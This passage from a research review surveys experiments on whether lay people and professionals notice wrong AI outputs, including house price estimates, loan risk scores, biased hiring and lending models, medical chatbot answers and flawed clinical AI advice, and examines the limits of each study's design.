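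Hemmer and colleagues scored people on accuracy, not agreement with the model, but did not separately test whether they found its worst estimates. The photographs made people's own guesses much better, so even someone who mechanically moved each of the model's estimates slightly towards their own first guess would have gained more with a photograph than without one. The researchers excluded 19 of 120 recruits, some for entering prices above the stated maximum and others as statistical outliers, which may have removed some of the least careful reviewers. Still, the result suggests that a home buyer who has seen a house might improve on an AVM's estimate.

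### Explanations that improved the average

In later experiments, researchers looked for explanations that make people's price estimates more accurate. Guo and colleagues tested one based on their measure of the value of information. They recruited 421 people in the United States to price houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features. They relabelled two of these, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y" and altered their scales so that participants could make little sense of them. One model used all six features, and another used only the four that participants could understand. The researchers added noise to the first model's inputs to make the two about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%.

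Participants priced 12 houses alone, then revised their figures after seeing a model's estimates. Some saw no explanation, some saw SHAP values (such as −$13,300 for having no fireplace), and others saw the SHAP values with highlights on the features where the model could add most to human judgment. The researchers chose these features by collecting unaided estimates from other people and calculating what those estimates left out.

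With the six-feature model, advice without an explanation cut participants' average error by 5.96 percentage points, advice with plain SHAP values by 5.88, and advice with highlights by 6.94. Plain SHAP values therefore made no measurable difference, while highlights reduced the error by about one more point, or $2,000 on a $200,000 house. With the four-feature model, which had less to add, advice with highlights cut the error by 5.31 points, compared with an average of 5.96 across all three displays, so the highlights seem to have done some harm there.

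Guo and colleagues did not count reliance as success, and they measured average error without testing particular wrong estimates. Their display would be poorly suited to finding errors anyway, because it marks where the model is likely to have information the user lacks, while a reviewer looking for mistakes needs to see what the user knows that is missing from the model. The researchers also disguised two of the features, which guaranteed that one model had something to add. They describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

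Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared SHAP values with two kinds of counterfactual explanation. Each counterfactual described a house that the model would have priced €50,000 lower. A point counterfactual gives single values, while an interval counterfactual gives ranges. To invent an example, the first might name a living area of 100 square metres and the second one of 95 to 105. The 236 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, priced houses from a synthetic dataset modelled on the Dutch housing market, using ten features. The experiment had three parts:

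1. In 20 cases, people saw the model's estimate and an explanation, except in a control group that had no explanation. They gave their own estimate and then learned the correct price.
2. In 20 more, they saw only the house, and estimated both its price and what the model would predict.
3. In the last 30, they chose whether to submit their own estimate or let the model decide. Half of these cases hid three of the ten features.

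In the first part, the errors of people who saw intervals were about a sixth of a standard deviation smaller than the control group's, on the researchers' transformed scale. The other explanations produced smaller improvements that could have been due to chance. Röber and colleagues describe intervals as clearly superior, but the differences between the three kinds of explanation were not statistically significant, so the evidence shows only that intervals were better than giving no explanation. In the second part, no group was reliably better at predicting the model's output, which suggests that the intervals did not teach people how the model set prices.

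In the third part, people who had seen intervals let the model decide more often than the control group did, but only when all ten features were visible. Röber and colleagues count this as evidence of trust, and therefore as a success. Letting the model decide may have been sensible, because people tended to make larger errors when they relied on themselves. But the experiment never varied the model's accuracy or deliberately included a bad estimate, and an explanation that made people accept every output would have scored just as well. Röber and colleagues acknowledge that a study would need to vary accuracy to show whether the extra trust was warranted.

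### Prices explained by similar sales

Appraisers commonly value a home by finding similar homes that have sold, known as comparables, and adjusting their prices for the differences. *Comparables XAI* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to explain a model's price estimates. The software changes each comparable, one step at a time, into the home being valued, and uses the model to calculate how much each step adds to or subtracts from the price.

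In one example from King County, Washington, the first comparable sold for $600,000. Reducing its living area from 1,180 to 910 square feet subtracts $76,800. Raising its condition from 3 to 4 adds $2,800, and moving it from 2.39 to 2.34 miles from downtown adds $44,800, for an adjusted price of about $570,700. A second comparable, which sold for $710,000, comes to $662,300 after similar adjustments. The software gives the second slightly more weight because it is more similar to the house being valued, and estimates that house's value at $620,200.

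This display makes some doubtful reasoning easy to see, such as the model adding $44,800 for a change in location of about 80 metres. It also shows that the model priced the first comparable 7.6% below its sale price and the second 11.3% below. A user who saw both errors might reasonably suspect that the model's prediction for the home in question, $504,600, was also too low.

In a preliminary study, Zhang and colleagues asked 25 university students to think aloud as they estimated house prices, salaries or energy use. One raised an estimate above the model's because the model had been too low on all the comparables. Another found that this correction didn't work when the model was too high on some comparables and too low on others. A third checked whether each adjustment went in a sensible direction and then followed the combined price. The $44,800 adjustment for being nearer downtown would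 have passed this check, because such houses usually do cost more. A fourth was convinced after a few practice cases and then felt too lazy to open the detailed steps.

The main experiment had 330 online participants, who estimated either house prices or salaries. They saw comparables with stepwise adjustments, with simpler one-step adjustments, with a regression formula fitted to the comparables, or with no adjustment. Each person gave a range that they were 90% confident contained the right answer. People who saw the stepwise adjustments had smaller errors, measured from the middle of the range, and gave narrower ranges. Results for the other three displays were about the same. Errors fell when people had two comparables instead of one and rose when they had four instead of three.

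A narrower range is better only if it still contains the true value. Zhang and colleagues also scored how much probability each range implied for the true value, and users of the stepwise display scored best on that measure too, so they were not merely overconfident. The researchers did not deliberately include wrong predictions or reward participants for agreeing with the model. Participants rated the detailed steps, if anything, as a little less helpful and harder to use than the other parts of the displays, although the display with those steps led to the best estimates.

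Zhang and colleagues then interviewed five property professionals with three to seven years of valuation experience. One said explaining an estimate through adjusted comparables would let valuers quickly verify the AI's reasoning, because it matches how they work. The same person treated a very large adjustment as a sign that the comparable was not similar enough. Another objected that the in-between houses are hypothetical and have no market price, so each further step might add uncertainty. The professionals judged the design without using it to price houses, so their approval does not show that they would have caught a bad estimate.

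### When a model no longer fits the market

Common sense can detect what is wrong with the three-bathroom apartment. A model can also go wrong because the homes it prices differ as a group from those in its training data, which statisticians call covariate shift. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) examines how people rely on models under covariate shift. In an extreme case, the New York formula would price a suburban house with three bathrooms and 2,000 square feet at $2.79 million, and anyone who knew the suburb would see that this was absurd. But if a shift made estimates 10% too high, no single figure would look absurd, and a lay user would need to compare many estimates with later sales to notice the error.

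Most lay users never make that comparison, so they have to judge a model by other signs, such as whether its predictions match their own. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that this agreement affects how much people rely on a model when they learn little about its accuracy. This could be a serious problem in a changing market. A buyer whose sense of prices is two years old will tend to agree with a model trained on sales from two years ago, and may trust it more for that reason even though both are out of date.

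*When Does Uncertainty Matter?* (2020) tested how showing a model's uncertainty affects people's estimates of apartment rents. People who saw how the model spread its probability over possible rents disagreed with its predictions less, whether the spread was narrow or wide. Those shown a wide spread were therefore not treating it as a warning to look for other evidence. The effect may depend on how much people know about rents and about machine learning.

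### Small stakes and half-known prices

Participants in all these experiments had little money at stake. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues paid a flat $1.00 to $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. Hemmer and colleagues paid £5, plus £1 to the most accurate tenth, and Röber and colleagues offered a chance at a £50 gift card. Under the bonus formula that Guo and colleagues used, a participant who was wrong by $30,000 on every house lost 30 cents. A buyer who overpays by $30,000 loses that full amount, and would presumably check the details of the house more carefully.

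Reviewers at work may be no more careful than these volunteers. A loan officer does not personally pay for an inflated valuation, may have a long queue of files, and sees far more than twelve estimates. Loan officers may therefore behave more like the student who stopped opening the detailed steps after a few cases than like a nervous first-time buyer.

The samples are also narrow. Nearly all participants in the Röber experiment had a university degree. The men made larger errors and chose the model less often than the women, and the researchers could not identify why. If an explanation's effect depends on who reads it, an average from one crowdwork site may not hold for a bank's customers.

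Participants' knowledge of house prices also limits what these experiments can show. Guo and colleagues chose the task because they thought it needed no domain knowledge, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues chose it because many people have thought about buying a home. Both are partly right, since almost anyone can see that three bathrooms are too many for one bedroom. But few people know how much a second bathroom adds to the price of a home on the Upper West Side, and without photographs or a model, Hemmer's participants made errors 54% larger than the model's. The experiments can therefore show whether lay users notice errors that they could spot with general knowledge. Most participants could not have recognised an error that only a local agent would notice, whatever the screen displayed.

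## Experiments on loan decisions and on medical advice to the public

Loan and health decisions are harder to check than house valuations, which can be compared with the price once the house sells. A lender's risk score is a probability, so one borrower's outcome cannot prove it wrong. A person who asks a chatbot about a stomach ache may have no answer of their own to compare with its reply. Participants' ability to check a system's output in these experiments therefore depended heavily on what the researchers showed them on screen, which was sometimes very little.

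### Forty loan applications and a risk score

Green and Chen (2019), in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, asked 732 people on Mechanical Turk to judge loans that the online lender Lending Club had made in 2015. Each participant read 40 short profiles and estimated the chance of default in steps of ten percentage points. Each profile gave the applicant's income, credit score and home ownership, and the loan's size, interest rate, length and monthly payment. A model used the same seven facts to produce a risk score. About 26% of the loans had defaulted.

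The researchers graded each estimate with the formula

score = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% earns 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if the borrower defaults. Over many loans, people score best by stating the risk they really believe in.

One group saw only the profiles. The other five also saw the risk score. Of these, one saw the score on its own, one saw it already filled in as the answer, one saw it after making a first estimate, one saw it with a list of the facts that had raised or lowered it, and one saw it and then learned whether the borrower had defaulted. The table gives the averages for four of the groups and the model, as well as a figure calculated from the default rate for someone who answers 30% every time.

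| Source of the estimates | Average score |
|---|---|
| People without the risk score | 0.757 |
| People with the risk score, told each outcome afterwards | 0.779 |
| People with the risk score | 0.802 |
| 30% for every applicant | 0.806 |
| People who estimated first, then saw the risk score | 0.813 |
| The risk score alone | 0.823 |

People who saw the risk score did better than people who did not, but no better than if they had answered 30% for all forty applications. Much of the score's benefit may have come from keeping people away from extreme answers. People who received outcome feedback gave more extreme answers. After the first case, they answered 0% nearly three times as often as before, apparently because they thought their estimates should be as definite as the outcome, where a borrower either defaults or doesn't.

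The people who estimated first seem to have learned from the risk score. Even before they saw it for a given loan, their estimates scored 0.799 on average, well above those of people who never saw it. In the New York apartment experiments, people had learned a model's mistake about bathrooms by working with it, but the same kind of learning helped here, where the model was better.

Green and Chen asked participants how accurate they thought the model's risk scores were. Each person saw a different 40 loans, so by chance the model was more accurate for some people than for others. The ratings did not rise with the model's actual accuracy in any group, and in two groups they were higher when the model had done worse. But four of the five groups never learned who had defaulted, so they could not have known how accurate the model was. Participants in the fifth group saw 40 outcomes each, and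 over so few loans the model's accuracy depends largely on luck.

Participants could check little else, because they had no facts that the model lacked and no payslip to compare with the stated income. They could have checked some of the facts against each other. For example, a $15,000 loan repaid in 36 payments of $300 would return only $10,800, so at least one of those figures would have to be wrong. The researchers did not plant such mistakes, so the experiment cannot show whether participants would have caught them.

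Only the group that saw an explanation followed the risk score more closely on loans where it turned out to be more accurate. But in a parallel experiment on criminal defendants, people who saw the same kind of explanation followed the score less closely when it was more accurate.

The only evidence on unequal treatment also comes from that parallel experiment, because the loan records did not give applicants' race, sex or age. Its 1,156 participants estimated how likely defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. They saw each defendant's race, which the model did not use. When the risk score was higher than the estimates people made without it, participants who saw the score alongside the profile moved about halfway towards it for Black defendants but only 12% of the way for white defendants. Having participants make their own estimate before seeing the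 score shrank this gap by about four fifths. Participants would have found the gap hard to notice, because they judged one defendant at a time and it appears only in averages over many cases.

A participant who copied the risk score for all 40 loans could expect to earn only about 13 cents more than one who worked without it.

### Giving investors some knowledge of lending

In *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, Dikmen and Burns (2022) tested whether lay people use an AI better when given knowledge that expert decision-makers consider important. They studied peer-to-peer lending, in which private investors lend to strangers through a website. Lenders usually charge riskier borrowers more interest, so a participant who knew this could have inferred a professional opinion of each borrower from the interest rate on the screen.

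Dikmen's thesis, *A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, describes an experiment in which 60 participants made investment decisions with an AI assistant. Some received domain knowledge on a separate display, some received it through the assistant, and some received none. Participants who received it relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and did better at the task, although their opinion of the AI changed little.

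Information about lending gives users a standard for judging the model's reasons, which an explanation of the model does not. However, the sample of sixty people in three groups was small, and people who rely less on an assistant may also override correct advice more often.

### Bank staff who could see the bias

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports a Joint Research Centre experiment for the European Commission in which the flaw was plainly visible. The researchers recruited 1,411 bank and personnel staff in Italy and Germany. About a third worked alone, a third saw recommendations from a "fair" model that ignored applicants' gender and nationality, and a third saw those from a "generic" model that used both.

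The applicants were 528 members of the public who had already completed a task. In the lending version, each received 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. This was tripled to 300 units, and applicants chose how much to send back, returning 108 on average. Bank staff later saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose one person from each pair to lend to. Their pay depended on how much one of their chosen applicants had returned. Personnel staff chose whom to hire for adding up numbers.

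The screen showed each applicant's characteristics with the model's grade for each one, a simple form of feature attribution. This is an example from the hiring version, with the generic model:

| | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | Male (++) | Female (−−) |
| Age | 18–34 (+) | 35–54 (=) |
| Nationality | German (+) | Italian (−) |
| Education | Middle (=) | Low (=) |
| Income | High (++) | High (++) |
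| Interview | Low (−) | Low (−) |
| Overall | + | − |

Anyone who crossed out the gender and nationality rows would see that age was the model's only other factor in A's favor. The researchers had also told staff that relying on this model might lead them to discriminate.

The staff followed the generic model as readily as the fair one. Those working without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, staff still favoured Germans but no longer favoured women. With the generic model, they favoured men over women and Germans over Italians.

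Even when the model's output clearly favoured one applicant, staff chose that person only about 55% of the time, close to chance. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation, whichever model they had. Although staff rejected many recommendations that would have earned them more, the generic model still changed which gender they favoured. Their own stated preferences influenced their choices about as much with either model as without one.

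Gaudeul and colleagues then held interviews and workshops with 13 of the participants. These volunteers saw themselves as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and put its interests ahead of their own idea of fairness when the two conflicted. The payments in the experiment also discouraged putting fairness first. In the researchers' checks, the generic lending model classified 91.7% of applicants correctly and the fair one 84.5%, so someone who discounted gender might have expected to lose money.

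The volunteers said they preferred to decide case by case when to override the AI. They welcomed AI for analysing data and for trivial decisions, but thought people were better at judging "soft" qualities. They doubted, for example, that software could grade an interview. They also wanted clearer guidance on what should prompt an override, and feedback on whether past decisions had turned out well.

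Interviews with 13 volunteers show how some staff explain their choices, but those explanations may not be the real reasons. The experiment also gave staff no chance to use the skill they claimed, because they saw an interview grade and never met the applicant. A loan officer who talks to borrowers might well add more. But the reviewers did not need to meet Applicant B to notice the two minus signs beside "Female". They lacked a reason to act on what they could see, or a rule requiring them to.

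### Medical answers that sound right

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), a preprint of *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (2025), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay readers could tell good medical answers from poor ones. They collected 150 questions that people had asked doctors on the website HealthTap and generated new answers with GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. Four physicians judged whether each AI answer was accurate, replying "yes", "maybe" or "no". On this basis, the researchers classed 56% of the answers as high in accuracy and 44% as low.

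In the main experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and one answer to each. They did not know whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer.

| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trustworthiness (1–5) | Would follow the advice (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

If low-accuracy answers are treated as errors, readers had a hit rate of 13%, meaning they accepted about seven in eight of these answers, and a false-override rate of 5%. However, an answer counted as low-accuracy if three physicians chose "maybe" and one chose "yes", so readers accepted some low-accuracy answers that no physician had called wrong.

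Readers preferred the AI's answers to the doctors', which they found harder to understand. Six other physicians rated the answers without knowing who had written them and found no significant difference in accuracy between doctors and AI. Both findings make the readers' preference less alarming.

In one example, a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. The AI answered that the surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctor answered no, because the usual cause is a collapsed lung, which doctors treat by draining the air through a tube. The AI's answer is short, calm and cautious, and nothing in its wording reveals that the operation is the wrong treatment. The participants could not examine the patient, ask a further question or see a source, so they had little to check the answer against.

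GPT-3 is several generations out of date, and newer models make fewer such mistakes, but a lower error rate does not make the remaining mistakes easier for a lay reader to notice.

### What people ask, and what they take away

People who ask a chatbot about their own symptoms can ask follow-up questions, which Shekar and colleagues' participants could not do. But the answer depends on what they choose to report, which adds another source of error. About one in six American adults asks a chatbot about health at least once a month, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026).

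In a randomised experiment with nearly 1,300 people in the UK, Bean, Mahdi and colleagues studied conversations in which people ask AI chatbots for medical advice. Participants received medical scenarios written by doctors, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, and had to decide what was wrong and what to do, for example see a GP or go to hospital (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Some used one of three language models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever else they liked, mostly search engines (Science News, *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*).

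The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites the results for identifying the condition, and Science News cites those for choosing the right action.

| | Models given the full scenario | People using the models |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right action | about 56% | about 44% |

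The two rows differ in where most of the errors arose. The models alone failed to name the condition in about 5 cases in 100, and people using them missed it in 60 more. For deciding what to do, the models alone were wrong in about 44 cases in 100, and involving people added only about 12. A better-informed user could therefore have prevented most of the errors in naming the condition, but a much smaller share of the errors in deciding what to do. Subtracting the models' errors gives only a rough estimate of the errors users added, since a person can also reach the right decision despite bad advice.

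People in the control group named the right condition more than 40% of the time, more often than the chatbot users did, and chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users. Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* reports that the researchers read 30 conversations closely and found that both users and models made errors.

About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users typed, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant, whose scenario described gallstones, told the model about severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details given in the scenario, such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. The participant could have checked the message against the scenario, but presumably didn't know that location and frequency mattered.

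In another pair of conversations, it is harder to say whether the user or the model made the mistake. Two people had the same scenario, a bleed around the brain, and both told GPT-4o about a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One wrote that it was the worst headache ever and had come on suddenly, and the model advised going to the emergency room. The other called it "terrible", and the model suggested rest in a dark room and over-the-counter painkillers. The second person left out the sudden onset, but a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also be signs of meningitis, so the model had enough information to recommend urgent care. It could also have asked how the headache began. The user could not have known from the reassuring reply that a few different words would have changed it. The only way to find out was to describe the symptoms differently and compare the answers.

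Participants sometimes made errors even after receiving a good answer, for example by ignoring a correct diagnosis. Replies often mixed good and poor recommendations, and the University of Oxford reports that users struggled to tell them apart. Participants may also have taken less care because they were judging made-up illnesses rather than their own.

Doctors deal with incomplete accounts by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients in which the diagnosis reached from the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final one in 66 cases. Bean argues that chatbots should ask such questions too, because users cannot be expected to write the perfect question. According to The Star, OpenAI said its current models ask follow-up questions about six times as often as the earlier version. This should reduce the number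 of missing details, but it would not help a user recognise a wrong answer to a complete question.

Such answers still occur. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a 2026 test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer product, that used written cases and no lay users. The system recommended too little care in 51.6% of clear emergencies and too much in 64.8% of cases that people could have managed at home. A user who followed this advice would sometimes visit a clinic unnecessarily and sometimes, far more seriously, stay at home with a dangerous illness.

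Tundra Space's *Improving AI-Assisted Medical Diagnosis and Triage by the General Public*, a registered trial, is testing an interface designed to help lay people share their symptoms more fully and interpret the advice. Veeva's *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, also a registered trial, compares the Chinese model DeepSeek with a search engine. It records each participant's guess before any help, so researchers can count how many people abandon a right answer after using the chatbot and how many correct a wrong one.

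### Risk calculators

Users of numerical risk calculators mostly don't have to decide what to report, because everyone fills in the same fields. A calculator for the ten-year risk of heart disease typically has fields for age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol. Users know some of these better than anyone else and can copy the rest from a test result, so they have a good chance of finding an input error.

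A health calculator's risk estimate is as hard to check as a loan applicant's risk score, since one person's health over ten years cannot refute it. Users can't verify the estimate itself, but they can change one answer at a time and see how the result changes. If switching from smoker to non-smoker leaves the risk unchanged, even a user without medical training can tell that something is wrong with the calculator.

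## Experiments in which clinicians receive wrong AI advice

Clinicians know far more medicine than the lay readers who accepted most of a chatbot's poor answers, so they should be better at recognising bad advice. Researchers usually test this by making an AI give wrong answers on cases where they know the right one, then counting how many clinicians follow the advice. This produces enough errors to study, but makes them much more common than in any product a hospital would knowingly buy. Such experiments can show that wrong advice misleads clinicians, but not how often this happens on a ward, where errors are rarer and staff can find out more about the patient.

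### Wrong advice about one patient

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly cannot keep the blood's oxygen and carbon dioxide at safe levels. For each patient, the clinicians judged separately whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term narrowing of the airways). They were given the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray, so they could reach their own diagnosis.

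According to The Hospitalist, the clinicians diagnosed two patients alone, then six with a model's predictions, then one with advice from a hypothetical colleague. Three of the six predictions came from models that the researchers had deliberately biased, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024). One such model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over.

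About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray influenced each prediction. With the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant features. Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, give the example of low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia. The accuracy figures below are from AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

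| What clinicians saw | Judgments correct | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Sound model | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Sound model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

Each clinician made nine judgments with a biased model, so a fall of 11.3 points means about one extra mistake per person. Most of the extra mistakes were diagnoses of a disease the patient did not have. Tiredness is an unlikely cause, because the same clinicians did better than their baseline on the other three patients in the series.

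The heatmaps made the fall 2.2 points smaller, a difference that could be due to chance. Jabbour had expected clinicians to see that the model was using the wrong part of the image and to stop relying on it. But two thirds of the participants did not know that a model could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. A clinician who doesn't know that a model can use age as a shortcut may see a highlighted bone and wonder what the model found there instead of suspecting an error.

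Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, let physicians choose whether to consult the AI, whereas clinicians in the previous experiment saw the predictions whether they wanted them or not. Qazi's 44 participants, all in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on large language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from GPT-4o available. The researchers offered half of the physicians the model's original recommendations and the other half a version with serious errors inserted into three of the six.

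Physicians in the original-advice group put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% in the altered-advice group. On a broader score that also covered the physicians' evidence and proposed next steps, the groups averaged 84.9% and 73.3%. Bad advice still affected these physicians after the course, but because all of them had taken it, the trial cannot show whether it helped.

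The physicians with altered advice still put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the altered cases, assuming that all six cases were equally hard and the groups did equally well on the unaltered ones. Not all of these correct diagnoses were overrides, because some physicians never looked at the advice. NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

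Qazi and colleagues had no group working without the chatbot, so the gap between their two groups combines the harm done by bad advice with the loss of good advice. Physicians who received the altered recommendations may or may not have done worse than they would have alone. In Jabbour's study, clinicians were less accurate with a biased model than without one.

### Errors that only show up over many patients

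A clinician who can't tell that one output is wrong may still notice that the system is malfunctioning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested this with an AI that got steadily worse. Of their 48 participants, 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. All participants listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal, while a screen showed the AI's classification and two pictures of the sound. They were told beforehand that the AI had been right 96% of the time in validation.

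The recordings came in four blocks of ten, always in the same order, and half of the recordings in each block were abnormal.

| Block | AI correct | Normal sounds called abnormal | Abnormal sounds called normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 of 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 of 10 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 of 10 | 5 | 5 |

Participants' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. They did worse than the AI in the first block and better than it in the other three, but in those three blocks they did worse than people working without it.

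Half of the participants classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer and could then change their minds. Their first answers, which serve as the unaided baseline, were about equally accurate across the four blocks, so the recordings had not become harder. The AI's wrong answers led participants away from correct ones, even when they had already given their own answer.

In the last block, every AI answer was wrong and there were only two options, so participants' 58% accuracy means they overrode 58% of the errors. In the first block, they must have overridden between about 9% and 21% of the AI's correct answers, depending on whether they caught its one mistake. If users override 58% of wrong answers and 15% of correct ones, their overrides fix as many errors as they introduce when the AI is wrong about 21% of the time.

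After the experiment, 6 of the 48 participants reported unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said it had.

The decline was harder to notice than the table suggests. Participants did not learn the right answers, so the main sign of trouble was that they disagreed with the AI more often. A physician who is right 75% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, would disagree with it on about three recordings in the first block, four or five in the second, five in the third and seven or eight in the last. Few people would notice the change between the second block and the third, and a disagreement does not show which side is wrong. Participants who answered first became less confident in those first answers as the experiment went on, although the answers were no less accurate, and their confidence fell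 sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to question their own judgment instead of the AI's.

The last block is the hardest to interpret because the researchers, as a further sign of malfunction, paired each sound with pictures from a different recording. The low accuracy could therefore reflect the AI's errors, the mismatched pictures or both. The pictures alone probably did not cause it, because participants also saw them when answering unaided, and those answers stayed about as accurate as before. But the pictures may have changed how people responded to the AI. The order of the blocks never varied, so fatigue or practice may also have affected the later ones.

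Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, gave participants the outcome feedback that the heart-sound experiment lacked. They ran two experiments with a total of 223 self-reported practising doctors, recruited through the survey site Prolific. Each participant saw 60 patients with an invented disease, one at a time. An AI had labelled half of the patients "highly sensitive" to a new drug and half "lowly sensitive". The participant decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were worthless because the drug's effect was the same in both groups.

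| | Experiment 1: useful drug | Experiment 2: useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Lowly sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rated effectiveness for "lowly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 51.0 | 47.2 |
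| Correct rating | 50 | 0 |

The correct rating is the recovery rate with the drug minus the rate without it. In both experiments, physicians treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients and thought the drug worked better for them. In the first, the average physician withheld a useful drug from 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients, about 7 of whom would have recovered only with treatment.

Following the labels in the first experiment also made them look accurate. Because physicians gave the drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with 14 of the other 30. A physician who counted recoveries in each group would have thought the AI was right. To see the error, the physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients only, which were 70% in both groups. The evidence was plainer in the second experiment, where about 21 of the 30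 patients in each group recovered whatever the physician did.

Some of the mistakes may have had little to do with the AI. In both experiments, the ratings of the drug for "highly sensitive" patients are close to 70, which is also the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Some participants may have reported that figure without considering how many would have recovered without the drug. People can make that mistake without any software. It would not explain why they rated the drug lower for the other patients.

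Vinas and colleagues did not include unlabelled patients or labels from a human expert, so their results do not show that physicians defer to AI in particular. They had found the same pattern among ordinary internet users in an earlier study, which did not attribute the classification to an AI. Physicians in the first experiment who called the AI more reliable did not follow its labels noticeably more. The task also left out most of the information a physician normally uses, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. Participants did not know whether anyone had tested the system, and may have assumed that somebody had, as staff often must when a hospital introduces new software.

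### Doses that most physicians rejected

A physician who decides on a dose has their own number to compare with the AI's. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe hourly doses of intravenous fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for patients with sepsis. The doctors always saw the patient's medical data. For some patients they also saw what other doctors had prescribed in similar cases, or the dose recommended by AI Clinician, a system trained on the records of 17,083 patients. Sometimes the AI's dose came with an explanation listing the five features that had contributed most to it.

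The AI's recommendation shifted fluid prescriptions by an average of 90 ml an hour compared with the doses chosen by doctors who saw only the data. The shift was 85 ml when the recommendation came with an explanation. Seeing other doctors' prescriptions instead produced a shift of 70 ml, which could have been due to chance. The explanation did not measurably increase the AI's influence, and doctors who called the explanations useful did not follow the explained recommendations more closely. Some doctors said the listed features made little physiological sense.

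Nobody knows the ideal dose for these patients, so a shift towards the AI's figure may have been good or bad for them. To test whether doctors would reject a clearly dangerous dose, the same research group built a simulated intensive-care room with a mannequin as the patient, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). In the study, 38 physicians each treated six simulated patients. They examined the patient, prescribed doses, saw the AI's recommendation and could then revise their own. They then said whether they would stop the AI's dose if a machine were about to give it automatically.

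For two of the six patients, the recommended dose was unsafe. One recommendation was to increase the vasopressor sharply in a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and already high blood pressure. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The first figure rises to 92% if it includes physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, because the colleague would probably have stopped the dose too. Requests for a second opinion rose from 40% before physicians saw any recommendation to 57% after an unsafe one.

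The nurse also followed a script to try to persuade each physician to accept one of the unsafe recommendations. Two junior physicians gave in and accepted a dose they had just rejected.

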